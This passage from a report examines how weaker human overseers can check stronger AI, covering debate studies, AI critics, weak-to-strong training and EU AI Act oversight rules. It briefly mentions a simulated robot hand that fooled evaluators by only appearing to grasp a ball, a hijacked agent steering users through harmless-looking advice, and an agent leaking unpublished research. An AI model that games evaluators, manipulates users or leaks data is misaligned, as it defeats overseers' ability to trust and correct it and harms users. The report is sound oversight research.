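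The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. The summary was easier to read than the agent's own record but no more reliable, because the researchers had based the ticks on that record. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the interface still showed a tick.

### Debates with human judges

Debate should make this kind of error harder to miss, because one of the AIs has a reason to point it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between two statements and said how confident they were. Those in the debate conditions then read a debate between two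 copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and answered again.

In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In another condition, people questioned a single AI that argued for the right statement half the time and the wrong one the other half. Their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, so part of the rise may reflect an unlucky start. With roughly 90 people in the condition, the margin of error is about ten percentage points (author's own calculation), so the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger if we include another condition, in which participants read a debate before discussing it in groups. Across both conditions, participants were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. The 28% who were at least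 85% confident were right 75% of the time.

Having several people read the debate and vote raised accuracy to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve people's answers.

People would have done much better by asking an AI directly. Five other models, including GPT-4o from 2024, chose the right statement between 85% and 93% of the time before reading any debate. This comparison is a little unfair, since debate is meant for cases where people can't trust an AI to answer honestly, but it does show that an AI arguing for a random side is a weak baseline. An AI in ordinary use argues for the answer it favours, which is usually right if the AI is good. *Confirmation bias* reported in 2025 that its researchers knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with a modern AI arguing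 for its own preferred answer.

Debate did less well in the DeepMind study. Participants who saw the AI argue for both verdicts judged 64.9% of the difficult sentences correctly, slightly fewer than those who had no help. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. The two arguments together were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored them.

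AI judges could read more, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results with them. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate was better than a single AI arguing one side, but only if the judge was already capable enough.

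### Relying on the helper

An overseer who gets help from an AI has to decide when to believe it. If the AI flags an answer as wrong, she should accept the objection when it is correct and reject it when it isn't, which is the same kind of problem she started with.

The helper can still make the problem easier. Suppose an AI answers 9,900 of 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, so the override threshold for an unaided overseer is 99. A critic that objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones raises 585 objections, of which only 90 are justified. If the overseer accepts all 585, she corrects 90 errors and spoils 495 right answers.

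But if she can check the objections, and accepts 95% of the justified ones and 5% of the others, she corrects about 86 errors and spoils about 25 right answers. The critic is 18 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. To correct at least as many answers as she spoils, she therefore needs to be only about 5.5 times as likely to accept a justified objection as an unjustified one (author's own calculation).

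An AI critic helps if its objections are easier to check than the answers. A programmer who can't review an entire program can quickly test the claim that it crashes when a list is empty. But if the objection is that the program's statistical method is unsuitable, she may be no better able to tell whether the objection is justified than to judge the program itself. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds bugs in code, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

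A critic's report that it found no problems is especially hard to check. The overseer can examine a specific objection, but without one she has to trust that the critic looked hard enough and reported what it found. It is also hard to tell whether an AI has missed evidence. In the DeepMind study, a program made sure that every quotation matched its source, so people only had to judge whether the source was trustworthy and supported the sentence. But they couldn't tell from the quotations what the AI had failed to find. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant who reviewed the web agent's work complained of being able to check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

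If the helper gives only a verdict or a confidence score, the overseer needs some other reason to think it is reliable, such as its record on cases with known answers. She could ask another AI to judge the helper, and another to judge that one, but this is useful only if it eventually leads to a claim that she can check herself and that settles the original question. The tenant can read both clauses the AIs quoted from her lease, but if the AIs disagree about which one a court would enforce, she still has to choose between two experts.

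## Training a strong model from a weaker supervisor

An overseer may not have to judge every answer if her imperfect judgements can train a model that judges better than she does. Suppose someone with weak French marks 1,000 translations as good or bad and gets one in five wrong. A language model with excellent French then trains on her marks. If it learns to copy her marks, including the mistakes, it will be wrong about as often as she is. But if it learns from their general pattern that the task is to spot bad translations, it can use its own knowledge of French and make fewer mistakes than she did.

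Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Debate and AI critics aim to improve the overseer's judgements, while this approach trains the model on her flawed judgements. Its success depends on which of her mistakes the model learns.

### Small models in place of people

It is hard to test this with people and a model that surpasses them, because nobody could mark the results. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small model and the superhuman AI with a larger one. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

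1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, which means training it further on one task, and have it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

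(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, or two thirds. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pre-training (the initial training on a huge amount of text) had taken about ten million times as much computation for the largest as for the smallest. Here is how much of the gap the students recovered:

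| Task | With ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last |
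| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and hardly ever over 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, although they were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' labels. On the language questions, the reward for confidence let a student keep its own answer when the label contradicted it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

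The weakest results came from predicting which answers people prefer, the task closest to an overseer's job. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots, so inaccurate ones will reward the wrong behaviour. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A perfect student would agree with a 60% accurate supervisor on exactly 60% of yes-or-no questions, so any higher agreement means that the two share some errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap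 on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels, so Burns and colleagues call it cheating.

### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their analogy fails, and both could make the results look too good.

The first is that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because it will have learned from human writing. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. A model that learns from the French speaker's marks might easily learn to predict what she would mark as good. Those predictions would fit her marks better than correct judgments would, because they would also match her mistakes.

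The second difference is that the students had probably already read material close to the test questions. Simple science questions, for example, appear all over the internet. A superhuman model may have learned its most advanced skills by trial and error, without seeing a person use them, which may make them harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues began to address this problem with an image model that had never trained on labels. It still did much better than AlexNet, the older image classifier that supervised it.

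They also suggest checking the analogy by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. Adults could then mark the results.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student model with 60% accuracy might learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. Goel and colleagues attribute such gains to complementary knowledge. The student can already answer some questions that the teacher gets wrong, and it learns to answer others from the teacher.

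*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that weak labels can bring out such knowledge in a small neural network. The pattern the strong model must learn is represented as a direction, and pre-training has narrowed the search to a small space that contains it. If that space has 100 dimensions, the strong model can find the direction from about 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples labeled by the weak model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof guarantees accuracy only up to the weak model's own precision, so it explains how a strong model can learn quickly from weak labels but not how it becomes more accurate than the weak model.

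Weak labels can't elicit knowledge that the strong model lacks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of language models saved at different points in pre-training and found that the ability to outperform a weak supervisor emerges abruptly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models, which had strong pre-training in maths and science, learned from weak supervision in those subjects but not on graph problems. Llama models failed to learn from it in all three areas.

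A student can also do better than its teacher by not learning the teacher's errors. For example, a small model might estimate house prices from floor area but make many small errors linked to irrelevant details, such as the colour of the door. A larger student model trained on these estimates learns the effect of floor area first because it is the strongest pattern. If training stops there, the student has learned the useful pattern and few of the errors, but with more training it will learn the errors too.

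Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out how much a student can gain this way. They scale the error so that a model that has learned nothing scores 1. In their model, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01. For some simple targets, a student that stops at the right time gets close to this limit. One that never stops ends up with exactly the teacher's error. (These results rest on an approximation that they checked in simulations but did not prove.)

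*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping training early. In the paper's simplest case, the student is no more capable than the teacher and trains in the same way. It can still do better, because a small set of labels doesn't contain enough information to reproduce all of the teacher's errors. With too few labels the student learns too little, and with as many labels as it has parameters it copies the teacher exactly. The paper cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding teacher-labelled examples also eventually removed the student's advantage.

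### What the teacher could not represent

Now suppose that road noise lowers house prices, but the small model can't take it into account. It will give the same estimate for two houses of the same size, even if one is on a quiet street and the other is beside a motorway. A student trained only on those estimates will learn to predict prices as if noise didn't matter. More labels from the small model won't help, because none of them reflect the effect of noise.

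Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, prove for linear models that if the teacher cannot represent something the student could, the student does worse than it would have with correct labels, even with unlimited data. Oliveira and Paquette likewise find that a student can suppress random variation in the teacher's answers but can't recover what the teacher could not represent.

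The students in both proofs start from zero and learn about the target only from the teacher's labels. GPT-4 started with everything it had learned in pre-training, so the labels only had to indicate which part of that knowledge to use. This difference explains why the proofs seem to contradict the experiments, where GPT-4 could surely represent many things that its tiny supervisor couldn't. The proofs therefore understate how well a model that already understands road noise can do. They apply better to cases where the student has to learn from its overseer what counts as a good answer. If she never notices a certain kind of harm, for example, her labels contain no sign that she would object to it.

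Another option is to ask less of the supervisor. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's work instead of supplying the answers. This improved the strong model's results on tests of reasoning and alignment. A comment can be useful even if the critic couldn't have solved the problem, as long as it isn't misleading.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

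Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, ask when a strong model should trust its weak teacher, whereas researchers who study reliance usually ask when a person should trust an AI. They train a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is correct, using the teacher's internal activity as it finishes the answer. The strong model then trains only on the answers predicted most likely to be correct.

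The network is good at discrimination, scoring 0.92 on general knowledge, 0.91 on chess and about 0.84 on maths, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. People who read language models' explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues scored about 0.6.

The table shows the accuracy of the largest student, Qwen3-14B, with a teacher less than a twentieth of its size.

| | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
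|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 0% |
| After training on randomly chosen teacher answers | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| After training on trusted teacher answers | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| After training on correct answers | 87.0% | 39.9% |

Choosing which answers to trust made a large difference in chess but only a small one in general knowledge, where randomly chosen answers from the teacher had already produced most of the gain.

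The general-knowledge results also show a weakness in the "performance gap recovered" measure. Before any training, the student's score was already 78% of the way from the teacher's score to the ceiling (author's own calculation). The measure would count all of this as recovered, although the teacher contributed none of it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's score.

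The teacher's answers could be better training material than correct ones partly because the chess answer key was imperfect. When a trusted move didn't match the key, the chess program Stockfish often rated that move higher than the official solution. But replacing these moves with the official ones lowered the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles mattered more. The network favoured easier puzzles, which probably helped smaller students but doesn't explain the gains of the larger ones.

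Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that a developer decide how much trust is enough by checking a small sample with known answers and calculating a statistical bound on the error rate. If 500 sampled answers pass the threshold and 4% are wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 9.5%. With only 100 answers, the rate could be as high as 12% even if all of them were right (author's own calculation). When the researchers aimed for at most 10% errors, they could keep only 16% of the teacher's answers.

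The method has limits that matter for human overseers. It needs correct answers to a related set of questions. It worked when the researchers switched to a new test in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the teacher's internal activity, which researchers can record from a language model but not from a person marking translations. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

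### Feedback from someone who is mistaken

If an overseer's mistakes follow from what she believes, a system that knew her beliefs could correct for them. In an early experiment at OpenAI, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes moved in front of the ball without touching it, and the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. Their approval rewarded the robot for the wrong behaviour.

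Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the evaluator's approval as approval of what she believed had happened. If the system has information that she believed the hand was holding the ball, it can infer that she values grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

In their model, she judges a video by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball and whether the ball is damaged. For each feature, the model multiplies how strongly she believes it is present by how much she values it, and her score is the sum of the results. Say she values a grasp at +10 and damage at −4. When she believes she sees a grasp without damage, she gives a score of 10. If she never believes that the ball has been damaged, her scores are compatible with any value for damage, so the system can't infer whether she minds it. One video in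 which she believes she sees both a grasp and damage is enough to show that she values damage at −4, because her score drops from 10 to 6.

The system can learn the two values separately only if she believes that some grasps damaged the ball and others didn't, whether or not she is right. If she thought every grasp damaged the ball, she would give each one 6, and the system would learn only the sum of the two values.

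Lang and Forré's Proposition 2.7 defines the remaining ambiguity as exactly those changes to the evaluator's values that would leave all of her feedback the same but alter the true score of something the AI could do. By Theorem 2.11, no ambiguity remains if every combination of features that could really occur can be produced by scaling and adding combinations she believes are present. She can therefore be wrong about every video and still reveal her values completely, provided the system knows what she believed each time.

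That condition is demanding, because if the system wrongly assumes that she mistook the hand's position for a grasp, when she liked the hand where it was, it will learn the wrong values. Lang and Forré therefore require only a belief model flexible enough to include her real beliefs as one possibility, and suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they don't test this.

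Knowing the overseer's values also doesn't establish what the AI has done. In one of their examples, the overseer can't tell whether a proof is correct. The system could learn from her feedback that she values correct proofs, but it would need another way to recognise them before it could reward them.

### Deciding whether to rely on the trained model

With weak-to-strong training, the overseer doesn't have to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones case by case, but she still has to decide whether to rely on the finished model. She can't calculate the performance gap recovered for a task nobody can mark, because all three scores in the formula require correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers won't exist for tasks that superhuman models solve and people can't evaluate. They used correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they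 set aside the largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

The supervisor's labels are a poor substitute for an answer key. If she is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the model agrees with her on 70%, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on who is right when they disagree (author's calculation). Perfect agreement would be a bad sign, because it would mean the model had copied all her mistakes.

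Burns and colleagues hope that some signs of success can be measured without correct answers, such as whether the model answers related questions consistently. Checking for consistency could expose a confused model, but a model that has learned to imitate an overseer with a consistent misconception could also pass.

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, without correct labels, no method can reliably tell whether a student has improved on its supervisor, even with unlimited unlabelled data. They study linear models and measure squared error. In their example, two possible sets of correct answers are compatible with everything the overseer can observe, including the supervisor's labels and the student's answers. Training reduces the error from 11.25 for the supervisor to 8.25 for the student under the first set, but increases it from 3.25 to 4.25 under the second (this report's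 calculation from their formulas).

The same paper offers some encouragement, because a few correct labels may be enough. To choose how much weight to give each of five supervisors, a developer has to estimate at most four unknown quantities, however large the student model is. An expert might be able to supply enough labels for that. If no expert can do the task, the overseer has to rely on the model's record on easier tasks and assume that what it learned there carries over to the harder one.

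## Decisions that stay with people for reasons other than accuracy

An overseer who can't improve an AI's answers by overriding them can still decide what the AI is for, which outcomes she wants, how much risk to accept, and whether to use the AI at all.

Suppose nobody on a city council can check an AI's design for a flood barrier. The councillors can still decide whether protecting the old town matters more than protecting the port, how severe a flood the barrier should withstand, and whether an AI should design it. Margondai and colleagues argue that people should shift towards contributing specification, verification and oversight. The councillors can't do much verification, so specification matters more.

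### What people want

Jain and colleagues, who ran the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, expect people to keep a role in oversight even if AI becomes better at rating answers. One reason they give is that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. People's values keep changing, and the researchers doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

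This view is right that the councillors should have the final word. If they understand the choice and prefer to protect the old town, an AI that predicted they would choose the port was wrong about their preference, however good its reasons.

But the definition covers less than it seems to, because it makes each person the authority only on her own preferences. Someone paid to rate chatbot answers often has to guess what other people would prefer, and an AI might guess better. People also misjudge what they will want later. Someone who is sure she would love living in the countryside may regret moving there, and an AI with data on thousands of similar moves might predict that regret better than she can.

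A more serious objection is that people can't say whether they prefer an outcome if they can't assess its consequences. Suppose the AI offers the council two designs, and the councillors choose the first because the AI predicts that it will spare the fishing grounds. If the prediction is wrong, they have voted for something they didn't want. Likewise, the evaluators approved of the robot hand because they mistakenly thought it had grasped the ball.

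The objection holds for choices between designs whose effects only the AI can predict. But the councillors still have useful preferences about outcomes, because they know what it would mean to lose the fishing grounds or have the port under water. It would therefore be better to ask them how they would trade one outcome against another than which design they prefer. They would still depend on the AI to predict each design's outcome, and they might not discover a mistake in its predictions for decades.

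### Setting the terms in advance

People can also apply their knowledge of what they want by setting rules before the AI starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, but occasionally reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what she cares about.

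Instead, she writes down the agent's rules and values, and when it must hand a decision back to her. The agent then works within these limits. Afterwards she inspects its records and justifications, and revises the rules.

The written rules have to include what Baum and colleagues call distal reasons, the broader plans and commitments behind an action. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail a passenger who cared more about arriving safely than quickly. Human assistants pick up such priorities through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand. She can't count on an AI to pick up her priorities, or on asking it to find out whether it understands them, so she has to state them explicitly.

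This gives the overseer a job she can do, but she has to evaluate the agent's work again when she inspects it. If one of her rules is to keep unpublished research confidential, she can search the sent emails for breaches. If another is to decline invitations that wouldn't help the group, she may never learn what came of the ones the agent declined. The agent's justification is little help, because it could be just as plausible for a bad decision as for a good one. So this kind of oversight works best with rules whose violations people can recognise.

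### Accepting an answer of unknown reliability

How much risk to accept can sometimes settle a choice even when nobody knows how reliable the AI is. Suppose accepting a right answer gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L, and rejecting an answer changes nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, accepting it is worth on average

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive, so that accepting is better than rejecting, when

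p > L ÷ (G + L)

The overseer who reviews an AI's code changes, with £1,000 to gain and £20,000 to lose, should therefore accept a change only if it has more than a 95.2% chance of being correct. But suppose she knows only that the chance is between 70% and 99%. This might be because the AI got 99% of routine changes right and 70% of the hardest ones engineers could check, and nobody is sure which its new work resembles. The table shows the average result of accepting a change, for different losses (author's own calculation).

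| Loss if the change is faulty | Chance of being correct that she needs | Average result at 70% | Average result at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 66.7% | +£100 | +£970 |
| £3,000 | 75% | −£200 | +£960 |
| £20,000 | 95.2% | −£5,300 | +£790 |
| £150,000 | 99.3% | −£44,300 | −£510 |

She should accept if the loss is £2,000 and reject if it is £150,000, wherever in the range the true figure lies. In general, knowing this range is enough to decide if the loss is less than about 2.3 times the gain (accept) or more than 99 times the gain (reject).

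Between those limits, the right choice depends on a probability she doesn't know. With a loss of £3,000, a cautious person might reject the change because accepting it could cost £200 on average. Someone else might accept it because rejecting it could mean missing out on £960. Both choices are reasonable, and reading the code more carefully won't help her decide between them because she can't evaluate it. The decision depends on how much risk her company is willing to take, which is for people at the company to decide.

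With a loss of £20,000, both of these people would reject the change, since they could lose £5,300 by accepting it and would miss out on at most £790 by rejecting it. But the company may be able to limit the loss to £2,000 by releasing each change to a few customers first and undoing it if something goes wrong. She then needs only a 66.7% chance that the change is correct, which is below the bottom of her range, so she can accept every change without judging any of them, provided the trial release costs less than £100 per change.

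This depends on noticing the faults in time. If a fault that escapes notice still costs £20,000, the company has to catch more than 98% of faults for accepting to be worthwhile at the bottom of the range, even if the trial release costs nothing (author's own calculation). That may be realistic for faults that crash the program, because people can notice a crash without understanding the code, but it is much less realistic for faults that quietly corrupt customers' records. Some losses also can't be undone, such as when the AI secretary sends the group leader's unpublished paper to a journalist.

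### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

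The delay did not change the article's wording. The table summarises the current text, from the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and shows which requirements an overseer can meet only by evaluating the AI's outputs (author's assessment).

| What overseers must be able to do | Does it require evaluating outputs? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Partly. Anyone may notice a breakdown, but not a plausible wrong answer |
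| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI | No, but this awareness can't tell them which outputs are wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | No. They have to know what a risk score means, which is different from knowing whether it is right |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Not to have this power, but usually to improve accuracy with it |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | No, if they can see that something is going wrong |
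| Have two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Yes |

(The last demand has exceptions. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.)

An overseer who can't evaluate outputs could therefore have every power on the list but be unable to use some of them well. Agents make monitoring even harder. In an example from *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a hijacked agent gives financial or health advice that looks harmless in each conversation but gradually steers the user's choices. Someone who checked the conversations one at a time might find no anomaly.

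*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law places its requirement about over-reliance on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of it. For an overseer who is weaker than the AI, awareness of over-reliance could backfire if it only makes her reject more answers.

Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who slightly lowered a system's average accuracy but stopped its most dangerous errors could still serve that aim. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14, but the text contains no such requirement.

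However, a person who only rubber-stamps an AI's outputs provides no meaningful oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight, with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and its natural reading is that a person must take part in the decision. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to set a threshold for effective oversight when there is no ground truth for what counts as "safe enough".

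### Whether human control is worth a loss of accuracy

Lange distinguishes two reasons for keeping people in control. One is that people may notice signs that an AI is wrong. The other is moral and concerns accountability, responsibility and autonomy. If the overseer can't notice the AI's errors, only the moral reason applies, and it has to justify any accuracy lost when she overrides the AI.

That loss can be large. If an AI diagnoses 95% of patients correctly and doctors with the final say get 90% right, leaving the decision to the doctors adds 500 wrong diagnoses per 10,000 patients. The philosopher Alex London argues that where medicine lacks a good understanding of causes, putting explanations ahead of accuracy is a mistake because patients could go undiagnosed. Doctors, after all, have often used treatments without knowing why they worked.

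In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) responds to London's argument by saying that an accurate AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when people have the final say. In one experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters given an AI that was 85% accurate did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman argues that good explanations would make an AI's outputs easier to check and help people challenge bad decisions and prevent similar ones.

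This is a good reason not to judge a system by the AI's accuracy alone. But if people do badly with an accurate AI, one could improve the results by removing the people instead of adding explanations. Buijsman accepts that if an unexplained system still produces better results despite these difficulties, its outcomes give no reason to object to it.

The remaining arguments don't depend on outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to present their case, plan their lives and get mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar argues that power over other people has to be legitimate, and that even the best possible results wouldn't make it so. On this view, a claimant who loses her benefits is owed a reason even if the decision was correct.

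These arguments are strong, but they mainly concern the person the decision affects, who is usually not the overseer. A patient who refuses a treatment an AI recommends takes the risk herself, whereas a doctor who overrides the AI takes it on her behalf, and her autonomy justifies this only if the doctor is acting on her wishes. So autonomy supports a right to be heard, to get reasons and to refuse, but gives much less support to an overseer's right to override.

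Accountability is a better reason to keep a person in charge, though it doesn't necessarily require her to approve each output. Baum and colleagues defend strict answerability, under which the person who sets an agent's terms must answer for what it does even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. If the AI secretary leaks a colleague's unpublished paper, the group leader owes the colleague an explanation, even though she never saw the email. She can reasonably answer for her choice to use the agent and for the limits she set. Requiring her to approve every output when she can't evaluate it would provide someone to blame without making the agent safer.

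Buijsman tries to avoid the trade-off by changing the AI's role, so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. In one system for diagnosing sepsis, the AI suggests possibilities to consider and tests to run, and doctors make the diagnosis from the test results. In a trial of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the scans independently, and either could send a patient for further tests. At a health insurer, an AI approves the claims it scores highly, and employees assess the rest without its help, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from a person.

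These arrangements are promising, but they depend on people being good at the part left to them. Suppose employees assess 100 of the insurance claims and get 85 right, whereas the AI would have got 95 right. The insurer makes ten more mistakes but gets decisions that a person can explain. If all the mistakes are wrongful rejections and nobody could successfully appeal against the AI, appeals would have to correct ten of the employees' 15 mistakes to match the AI's five (author's own calculation).

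Appeals might make decisions more accurate, because a claimant who knows why she was rejected can supply a missing document or point out an error. But this works only if somebody can recognise that the rejection was wrong. If nobody can evaluate the task, an appeal could still give her a hearing and a person who has to answer to her, but she would have no particular reason to expect a more accurate decision.
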